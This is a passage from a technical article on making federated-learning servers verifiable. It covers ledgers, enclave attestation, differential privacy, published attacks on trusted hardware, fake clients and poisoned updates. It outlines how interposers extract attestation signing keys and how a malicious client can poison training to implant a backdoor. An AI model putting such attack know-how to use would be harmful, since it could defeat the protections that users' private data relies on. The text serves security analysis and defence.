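2. The server adds this hash to an append-only log, in the position reserved for round 7's inputs.
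3. The enclave checks the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures. It continues only if the entry matches its own inputs.
4. It releases the new model with an attestation report, and the server records both hashes in the next position.

A duplicate or rolled-back enclave can then only repeat the calculation on the same inputs. If the program adds noise, it should derive the noise from a sealed secret and the ledger entry, so that repeating the calculation gives the same result. Otherwise, the server could average many results to remove the noise.

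The enclave does not need to check that it has the latest version of the log. An older version either contains the same entry for round 7 or has no entry for that round yet, in which case the enclave releases nothing. But forking becomes possible again if enough witnesses collude to support a split view of the log.

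## Google's Confidential Federated Computations

Google already combines enclaves with a public log to process data from Android phones on a large scale. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes the design, which Google published in April 2024 and expanded in March 2025. The log records which programs may process the data that phones upload, but it does not record models. A phone can therefore find out what the server is able to do with its upload, but not whether it received the same weights as other phones.

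The paper uses "ledger" to mean an enclave service that holds decryption keys, not a public ledger. The public record is Rekor, a transparency log run by an independent non-profit.

Google has since replaced the "ledger" with a key management service that does a similar job. According to the system's code repository, Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, the ledger tracked the use of every upload, so its workload grew with the amount of data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version in which each processing pipeline keeps its own record, which can be as short as a rule against using data from before a certain date.

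### From the phone to the released result

Data moves through the system in five steps:

1. The server sends the phone a task and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the result. The task can be a database query or a training program, and the phone runs it on its own data.
2. The phone receives a public encryption key and attestation evidence from the key service. It checks that a genuine processor signed the evidence, that every layer of software from the firmware up is an approved version, and that this software created the key. It also checks the access policy.
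3. If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts its result and uploads it.
4. Later, the server starts a processing program in another enclave. That enclave sends its own evidence to the key service, which releases the decryption key only if the program and its privacy settings match the policy.
5. The program encrypts anything it passes to another enclave. Only the last program may release an unencrypted result, normally after adding noise for differential privacy.

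In the paper's example policy, one program selects fields from each upload, and a second sums them across phones with a required level of noise. Each program may read the data once, and no other program may read it.

The server can't change the policy after the upload. The phone encrypts its result with a one-time key, then encrypts that key for the key service in a way that binds the key to the policy. Decryption fails if anyone presents a different policy.

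Phones check only the key service, which checks the other enclaves for them, so the processing programs do not have to be running when phones upload. The key service keeps its keys in the memory of several enclaves, together with the record of what each pipeline has already released. If an operator restarted all of these enclaves to erase that record and rerun an analysis from an old state, the restart would also erase the keys.

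The keys also expire, after which nobody should be able to read the uploads. But enclaves have no trustworthy clock. Phones reject a key if its dates look wrong, but after the upload the operator could give the service old timestamps and keep the data readable for longer than promised.

### What Rekor makes public

Google signs a hash of the key service's software and a hash of each access policy, and publishes these signatures, called endorsements, in Rekor. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that phones require an inclusion proof for both before they upload anything.

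Outsiders can also inspect individual phones, but they learn less this way than by monitoring Rekor, where they can see every policy that any phone would accept. A tester who follows Google's instructions, *Remote attestation verification*, connects an Android phone to a computer, turns on extra logging and leaves the phone alone for several hours. The server may never select that phone, and if it does, the logs cover only what that phone received.

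An endorsement is only Google's statement that the software behaves correctly. To test it, an auditor can rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the hashes. This works because Google uses reproducible builds, which always turn the same source code into an identical file. With an ordinary build, harmless details such as the date could change the hash, and the auditor could not tell them from a hidden change to the program.

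Someone still has to read the code that runs inside Google's enclaves. Google offers two versions of the enclave system software. One leaves out the Linux kernel to keep the amount of code small, and the other includes it for speed and convenience. The key service runs on the version with Linux. The design also lets phones require a second endorsement from an independent auditor, but the production system did not use this option in March 2025.

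The log prevents the server from secretly giving different clients different policies or key-service software. Cheu and colleagues leave out the qualification "secretly", but it is needed because Rekor can hold several valid policies at once, and a phone cannot use an inclusion proof to check whether other phones received the same one. The phone also has to trust Rekor's operator to sign proofs only for entries that are in the public log.

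### What the system verifies about the weights

The March 2025 paper describes two ways to train a model. In the first, phones compute updates as in ordinary federated learning, and enclaves combine them. The software that starts each round and sends out the latest model runs outside the enclaves. In this design, phones do not hash the weights, compare them with other phones' weights or look them up in Rekor. A server could therefore send one phone the real model and the other phones weights that suppress their gradients, and every phone's checks would still pass.

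In the second, phones upload encrypted training data and the enclaves compute the gradients. The phones receive no weights for training, so they have nothing to compare. The operator supplies the model's starting weights after the enclave has produced its attestation evidence, so the evidence does not cover them. The design restricts what the operator can load this way, but the restriction is meant to stop anyone from overwriting the program.

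*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the production version of this second method. The access policy contains the full text of a Python training program, which becomes public when Google logs the policy. The operator can load any other information the program needs while it runs, and that information stays private. An auditor can therefore read how the program uses the weights but cannot see the weights themselves.

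| Item | Who checks it | What they check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Key service's software | Phone | Attestation evidence and Rekor |
| Access policy | Phone | Rekor |
| Programs that process uploads | Key service | Access policy |
| Weights sent to phones | Nobody | – |
| Weights loaded into an enclave | Nobody | – |

Google could add a check to the first method by putting a hash of each round's weights in the access policy, which phones already look up. A run of 3,000 rounds would then need 3,000 policies. The phone-auditing design by Takagi and Hasegawa includes a similar check.

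### How noise can make equal weights less necessary

Google's design instead limits what anyone can learn from the result, whatever weights the clients used. It relies on differential privacy, which requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one client's data, and any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole calculation, including the noise. When ε is small, each result is almost as likely with one version of the client's data as with any other. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

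To achieve this, the program in the enclave limits the size of each client's contribution, sums the contributions, and adds noise in proportion to the limit. In the earlier gradient suppression example, clients A, B and C return zero, so the sum reveals D's update of 4 to the server. Suppose the program restricts every update to between −10 and 10 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 50. If the noise is −31, the server receives −27.

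Knowing that the other three clients contributed nothing hardly helps the server work out D's update, because the noise still hides it. If D's update had been −10, noise of −17 would have given the same result, and normally distributed noise is only about 1.14 times as likely to be −17 as −31. The server cannot remove this noise by changing any client's weights.

The definition covers every possible dataset, including one in which all the other clients are fake. This is an advantage over rules that count contributors, such as the per-element threshold that Suimon and colleagues proposed. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer such a rule, which would release a figure only if at least k devices contributed to it. They recommend it only where people already trust the operator, because fake clients can count toward k.

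#### Code that nobody has to trust

The bound also holds if the code that processes each client's data is secret or malicious. *Confidential Federated Computations* counts model designs and weights as part of this code. Harmful weights can change what a client contributes, but the program then limits that contribution and adds the same noise.

This works only if the untrusted code handles one client at a time, returns one output for that client and keeps no data between clients. If it could process 1,000 clients' data together and return 1,000 copies of D's update, D would have up to 1,000 times as much influence on the sum as the noise can hide. The published part of the program therefore has to erase the untrusted code's memory after each client.

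The program must also protect any setting it derives from the data. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, a program limits how many categories each person may contribute to, and it sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number that people actually contributed to. To learn whether Alice contributed to one category or two, an attacker mixes her encrypted upload with 82 fake ones that contribute to one category and 17 that contribute to two. Alice's number is then 83rd out of 100 in order of size, so the percentile equals her number. Even if the program kept the percentile secret, the attacker could estimate it from the amount of noise in the result. Google's system avoids this by calculating the percentile from a separate random sample of the uploads and adding noise to it too.

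Noise does not prevent backdoors, as the medical chatbot test showed, and it is not evidence that the server started from reasonable weights.

### Making sure that someone adds the noise

Pasquini and colleagues considered noise as a defence against model inconsistency but rejected having the server add it after aggregation, because a malicious server could leave it out.

Google once relied on its own server in this way. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Gboard looked for words missing from its dictionary. In one method, secure aggregation gave the server a combined list of all these words and their frequencies, and the server was then supposed to apply differential privacy. Before applying it, the server could have read the list, including usernames or card numbers that only one person had typed.

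Clients can avoid relying on the server by adding noise themselves, but this makes the result much less accurate. If 10,000 clients each add independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√10,000, or 100σ. A trusted program that adds noise once, after summing, can give the same protection with noise of standard deviation σ.

In Gboard's second method, the phones added the noise. The method built up words letter by letter, with 500,000 users voting at each position. The words it found made up only about 17% of the missing ones in English and Indonesian. The privacy guarantee was weak if the server examined individual votes, with ε = 10 per word. In principle, a vote could multiply the odds that a user had typed a particular word by about 22,000 (e¹⁰). The guarantee was stronger if the server examined only the totals, with ε = 0.315.

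Attestation addresses Pasquini and colleagues' objection because the phone verifies before uploading that only a program that adds the noise can get the decryption key. The program adds noise only once, so the result is far more accurate than if every phone added its own. The noise still reduces accuracy somewhat, and the result leaves out words that too few people typed. Clients also have to trust the hardware, whereas noise added on the phone would protect them even if an enclave failed. The design does not try to resist physical attacks on the processor.

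Google first used the new system in production for this same task. Van Overveldt and Ramage report that it discovered 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the method in which phones add the noise took weeks. The guarantee was ε = ln 3 per device per week, so, leaving aside δ, one week's result can at most triple the odds that any suspicion about a user is true. If the server's operator thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone had typed a certain word, the result could raise this to about 3 in 1,000. The limit triples with each further week in which the phone contributes, so after four such weeks the odds could have grown by a factor of up to 81.

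### Statistics about the use of AI

In October 2025, Google announced a system for learning how people use its AI features. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Phones encrypt and upload some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Inside an enclave, the language model Gemma 3 4B sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders and business meetings. The system then releases noisy topic counts with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1.

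The language model is an example of per-client code that nobody has to trust. Developers can change its instructions at any time, and even the answers to a question meant to single out one person would pass through the same noisy count. The operator supplies the model's weights at runtime, and the access policy does not specify them. The program resets the model after each transcript so nothing carries over to the next.

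Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as applying to each user. According to Cheu and colleagues, however, the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so whoever sets up the task has to control how often phones upload. If a phone sent five transcripts in separate uploads, its user's guarantee could weaken to ε = 5.

In a 2026 conference talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon reports that these workloads process up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. They run only on ordinary processors, which makes it difficult to use language models with more than 20 billion parameters.

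### Cryptographic aggregation inside enclaves

In the Recorder system, the enclave decrypts each transcript, so anyone who broke into the enclave could read the transcripts. In May 2026, Google announced a way to avoid this for simpler statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that combines enclaves with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone encrypts its value so that the server can add the values without decrypting them. Small committees of other phones then help the server decrypt the total, which includes noise.

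No enclave holds an individual phone's unencrypted value, so the values stay protected even if the hardware fails. The enclaves provide evidence that the server is running the published protocol. Each phone sends its contribution in a single message instead of staying online for several rounds.

Google is applying this to SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone, to measure how accurate the detection is without seeing the content. Google uses the method to collect statistics, not to train models. The method computes sums, whereas training in an enclave requires a program to read each person's data and compute a gradient. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to support more kinds of calculation.

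### Model training in 2026

Google now also uses enclaves to train models for Gboard. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected this "soon". In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to private synthetic data, still described it as a promising possibility. Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the system was in production.

It uses the second of the two training methods, so phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. This departs from the original promise of federated learning that raw data would stay on the device. Each phone uploads once, and the enclaves then run all the training rounds without the phone.

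For a Japanese model, the enclaves trained on data from all 17.8 million uploads that Google had collected in about six days. The older system used 8.5 million phones in 38 days. It never offered work to another 20.5 million phones that were available at some point, and 6.5 million more received work but did not finish it.

Having all the data at the start also reduces the noise needed for training. With 11.8 million uploads for an English model and 6,500 used in each round, the program takes about 1,800 rounds to go through them all. In 5,000 rounds, it uses each upload at most three times, at widely spaced intervals. The older system depended on when phones were available, so some phones contributed more often. The table compares the two systems at the same level of privacy.

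| English model, 5,000 rounds | Older system | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that use one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier (relative amount of noise) | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Daly and colleagues then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the enclaves performed about as well as the existing one on typing speed and how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest models trained this way so far have 10 million parameters.

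The new model also had a stronger privacy guarantee. Google measures this with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), in which a smaller number ρ again means stronger privacy. The value was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. A standard formula converts ρ to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 4.7 for the new model and about 8.3 for the old one. An ε of 4.7 allows the odds that a suspicion is true to rise about 100-fold, so a 1 in 1,000 chance could become roughly 1 in 10. This is an upper limit, and a real attacker may learn much less. But it is a looser limit on an operator who loads harmful weights into the enclave than the word-discovery system's, which allows the odds to at most triple in a week.

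## Trust that remains in hardware, client software and client identities

Google's guarantee fails if someone can forge the attestation evidence that phones check, or if the software on the phone skips the check. Secure aggregation needs no special hardware, but it fails if the other clients in the cohort are fake. A client that checks its weights therefore still has to trust some combination of processors, apps and other clients.

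### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between a processor and its memory modules along wires called the memory bus. Servers with TEEs encrypt this data, so someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled values. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that get around the encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

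Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only read the bus. The third, Battering RAM, also redirects the processor to the wrong part of memory. All three require physical access to the server but little money. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of its interposer at under 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up built from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

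WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address. An observer cannot decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears again at that address. Chuang and colleagues say Intel adopted this kind of encryption to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To create a signature, the processor works through a secret one-time number k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up an entry in a table. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry while the processor fills the table, then watches which ciphertexts the processor reads back. With a 16-entry table, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal all of a 256-bit k.

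In ECDSA, a common signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. Ignoring the modular arithmetic,

s = (h + r·d) / k

where h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. Someone who knows k can rearrange this to get d = (s·k − h) / r. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

Researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys. With it, they could sign a report for any program on a computer with no protection. Because the key came from a fully updated machine, the forged reports passed as coming from trusted hardware. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check for graphics processors by presenting evidence from a different computer.

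Intel (2025) replied that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside what its memory encryption is meant to protect against. It took the same position on TEE.fail. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD ruled out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because its SEV-SNP technology does not cover physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update.

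### New attacks in 2026

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged an attestation report without stealing any key. Their interposer costs $159 in parts, and an attacker can install it in minutes. It silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel's TDX, they used this to take control of the memory that holds a virtual machine's measurement. They started a machine with their own program, overwrote its measurement with that of an approved program, and had the hardware sign a report containing the false measurement. Intel's optional integrity mode does not prevent this forgery.

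Other attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks AMD's SEV-SNP through the server's start-up firmware, which the cloud provider controls. The security processor normally writes a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Malicious firmware diverts those writes, so the table remains unprotected even though the system reports a successful start. The server's operator can then alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026), a later attack from ETH Zurich, achieves the same result by diverting the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls.

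AMD treats software attacks as its responsibility. It released patches for the Fabricked attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD planned to send server makers the last of its main firmware fixes for Mior in December 2026. The article also describes StackWarp, which lets a server's operator run malicious code inside a protected virtual machine. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, extracts data from protected machines.

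| Attack | Made public | Technology affected | Access needed | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Puts Intel signing keys at risk |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical | Extracts a signing key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Extracts an Intel signing key |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Can take over a program after attestation |
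| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Forges reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical | Forges TDX reports |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Forges reports |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Leaks data, with no forgery shown |

### Losing secrecy and losing the signing key

In designs that keep no secrets in the enclave, such as VerifiableFL, the records of how the server computed the weights remain reliable even if an attacker reads everything in the enclave.

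A server that has the hardware's signing key can defeat these designs too. It can choose harmful weights, sign a false report saying that the approved program produced them, and convince any client that relies on the report. VerifiableFL protects the key in a separate security processor, but this is not enough, because Fabricked and Mior forge SEV-SNP reports, and VerifiableFL builds on SEV-SNP.

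The tested version of VerifiableFL uses a virtual security chip, which keeps its signing key in the protected machine's encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside such a machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A similar attack on the virtual chip would probably work unless the chip's software took special precautions.

Forged attestation does the most immediate harm when clients upload data for an enclave to decrypt. The server can create its own encryption key and forge an attestation report to make it appear that an approved key service created the key. Clients then encrypt their data with that key, and the server can decrypt it.

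A public ledger is still partly useful after attestation fails. If the server forges an attestation report for harmful weights, clients that check the ledger will all have the same weights, and the entry will still be evidence of what the server announced. If someone later discovers that the machine's key had leaked, auditors can find every round whose entry depended on that machine, but they no longer have evidence of where those rounds' weights came from.

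### Where the hardware is

Existing processors are unlikely to be fixed, so some TEE users now try to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept reports only from specific processors. Intel says that platform owners can use certificates to identify the machines they control. A federation could publish a list of approved certificates in its ledger, so that a key stolen from a machine without an approved certificate would be useless.

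This works best when the data centre's operator is independent of the server's operator. Three hospitals that rent machines from a large cloud company may reasonably trust the company's staff more than one another's. But a phone user who wants protection from the company running the data centre gains little from learning that the processor is there.

*Confidential Federated Computations* leaves physical attacks out of scope because they "require a very high degree of sophistication". Google's engineers wrote that before the 2025 attacks, and the claim is harder to defend now that an interposer costs $159. They also argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works or the rest of the platform is uncompromised, but a data-centre insider who can alter both the software and the memory bus could defeat both protections.

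SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. An attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, because the attestation identifies the software but not the particular server. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

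Diverting a client to a machine other than the attested one is a serious risk for uploads, since the client may encrypt private data for the wrong machine. Diversion matters less for checking weights. If the attestation report contains a hash of the weights, the client can hash its own copy and compare, whichever machine delivered the file. The client still has to know that the machine that signed the report was trustworthy.

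### The app that runs the checks

On phones, the company that runs the server often also writes the app that is supposed to check the server. A dishonest company would not need to send altered weights, because its app could upload the user's data directly.

The checks are more useful against someone who controls the server but not the app, such as an intruder or a rogue employee. They also make it harder for the company to cheat without leaving evidence. A server can send altered weights to one phone for a single round and then delete them, but to disable the checks, the company would have to change software that stays on people's phones, where researchers can examine it.

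#### Open code and reproducible builds

If the company publishes the app's source code, outsiders can see which checks the app should make and what happens when one fails. If the company also uses reproducible builds, as Google does for its enclave programs, outsiders can check that the installed app came from that code. *Confidential Federated Computations* notes that Apple has open-sourced neither the phone nor the server software for its federated learning system, so outsiders cannot compare the installed software with its source code.

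App stores complicate the comparison because they may add signatures or package an app differently for each type of phone. Testers have to separate these changes from changes to the program. Apple also encrypts the iPhone apps in its store, which makes them harder to extract and compare.

A matching app on a researcher's phone does not show that everyone has the same app. The company could enter a hash of every release in a public log, and each phone's operating system could block any release that is not in the log. Users would then have to trust the operating system to do this.

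Identical apps can behave differently if the server controls their settings. Companies often use remote settings to turn features on or off without releasing a new version. If one of those settings controls the ledger check, the server can turn the check off for a single target. Developers can prevent this by making the check unconditional or by recording the settings in the ledger alongside the weights.

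#### Checks that fail silently

Suppose 2% of phones cannot obtain a ledger proof in a typical round. To keep these phones, the developers let the app train without a proof and send the server a warning. A dishonest server can then send client D altered weights and withhold the proof. D's app treats the missing proof as a network fault, trains on the weights and uploads the update.

The other 98% of checks give D no protection, because the server decides which client's proof is missing. Many web browsers had the same problem for years. They accepted a website's certificate when they could not check whether the issuer had revoked it, so an attacker could use a stolen certificate by blocking that check.

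The app should refuse to train without a proof and keep a record that the user or an outside monitor can read, since a warning sent only to a dishonest server is useless.

Auditors can test for silent failures by running the app with a test server that sends a wrong hash, an outdated proof or no proof. The app should refuse to continue in each case. Auditors still need to read the code, because the app could detect the test or contain a setting they did not try.

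#### Independent clients

Another organisation could write its own client from a published specification. Its users would not depend on the company's app, and they could save the hash of every model they receive. If one of those hashes conflicted with the ledger, they would have evidence that the server had cheated.

However, the server may be able to recognise the independent client and treat it honestly. It can also refuse to serve that client. An independent client protects people who use the company's app only by making it more likely that someone will notice an attack.

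Hospitals are in a stronger position than phone users because they can write client software together, have someone they trust review it, and install updates only after another review.

### When the other clients are fake

Suppose clients A, B, C and D return 5, 7, 9 and 4. All four hold the same honest weights, the hash matches the ledger, and an attestation report correctly describes how the server produced the weights. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum, 25.

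| Clients the server controls | Updates it already knows | What it learns by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A + B + C + D = 25 |
| A and B | 5 + 7 = 12 | C + D = 13 |
| A, B and C | 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 | D = 4 |

In the last case, the server learns D's update even though every check on the weights passed. It does not need to alter the model, interfere with the masks or suppress anyone's gradient. The fake clients do not need to train, since the server can choose their updates. D's update is hidden only among the updates of other clients that neither belong to the server nor share theirs with it.

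Gilbert argues that Google's work on secure aggregation did not adequately address such a server, because that work assumed trustworthy keys and an honest list of participants. Encrypting a message for a particular recipient does not make that recipient trustworthy. Gilbert also declines to rely on outside parties, because the server's operator might bribe, compromise or impersonate them.

#### Key directories

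A key directory prevents the server from replacing A's key with its own, but not from registering A as a new client. A public directory at least makes mass registration visible, and an independent registrar can require something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a hospital licence.

The available evidence of a client's identity is weaker for phones. A telephone number or email account costs little, and stricter identity checks would require people to reveal more about themselves to join a system meant to protect their privacy.

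#### Choosing the cohort at random

If fake clients are a minority of those registered, random selection makes it very unlikely that they will fill a cohort. The server first records the available clients' keys in the ledger. A public source then releases a random number b, and anyone can compute the hash H(b ‖ key) for each client. Clients whose hashes fall below an agreed threshold join the cohort.

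Suppose the threshold gives a cohort of 100 from a very large list. If half the listed clients are fake, the chance that exactly one member of the cohort is real is less than 10⁻²⁸. If 90% are fake, the chance is

100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 1 in 3,400 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, there is a 95% chance that it happens at least once.

The server can still cheat when it compiles the list, by leaving out most real clients and claiming that they were offline or replied too late. A phone can detect that its own key is missing, but it cannot easily prove that it was available.

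After the selection, the server can also falsely report that real clients dropped out. If the protocol requires at least t surviving clients and f members of the cohort are fake, the server can reduce the number of real clients to t − f. With a minimum of 67, at least 57 real clients remain if there are 10 fakes, but only seven may remain if there are 60. The minimum therefore has to exceed the largest plausible number of fakes by a wide margin.

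#### Attesting phones

Device attestation makes fake clients harder to create. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and running an approved app, so the server can no longer simulate thousands of them in software.

The server's operator could still buy 99 phones for $9,900, at $100 each, and use them against a different target in every round. The operator could also use a leaked device key to imitate many phones until the manufacturer revoked the key. The company that vouches for the phones may also run the server. Google, for example, manages the certificates used for attestation on many Android phones.

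If clients can recognise a phone's attestation key, they can limit that phone to one place in the cohort. But the same key could let others track the phone from round to round. Requiring an approved app also excludes independent clients, which are one way to check that the company's app behaves as claimed.

Noise from an attested program can protect D even if every other client is fake, but this protection again depends on the hardware.

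### What an honest result can reveal

Even when secure aggregation works correctly, the sum can reveal individual updates. Suppose all four clients are real, and every update must be between 0 and 10. If the sum is 40, each update must have been 10.

Background knowledge can also reveal whose data contributed to an update. If a keyboard model's combined update shows that someone typed an Icelandic word, and an observer knows that only one member of the cohort speaks Icelandic, the source is fairly obvious. Larger cohorts make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

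The finished model can also leak data to people who never saw an update. Gilbert cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that language models memorise parts of their training data and that users can extract some of it. Another attack, by Hitaj and colleagues, uses a generative model to produce examples that resemble the training data. Neither attack requires the server to send anyone the wrong weights.

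Differential privacy limits leakage from both the sums and the finished model.

### Poisoned updates

A client can deliberately send a harmful update, which is called poisoning. Suppose a weight is 10 and the server adds the average of four updates to it. Late in training, the three honest clients return values close to zero. To move the weight to about 12, a dishonest fourth client can return 8, which raises the average to about 2. The server then correctly computes the new weight from the updates it received, and the ledger and attestation report accurately record this.

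Limiting the size of updates would slow the attack. If no update may exceed 1, the dishonest client can add only 0.25 to the weight each round and needs eight rounds to reach 12. But the backdoor may not need a large change, and a client with several fake identities can move the weight faster.

The server could instead use an aggregation rule that resists extreme values. If the updates are 5, 7, 9 and −100, their average is −19.75, but their median is 6. Ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only the sum, −79, so it cannot calculate the median or tell who sent the extreme value. Clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden updates are within the limit, but a small update can still be harmful.

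Client attestation, as in the Sentinel system, can confirm that a device ran the approved training program, but not that the training data is accurate. For example, someone could photograph stop signs, label them as speed limit signs and run the approved program on those images.
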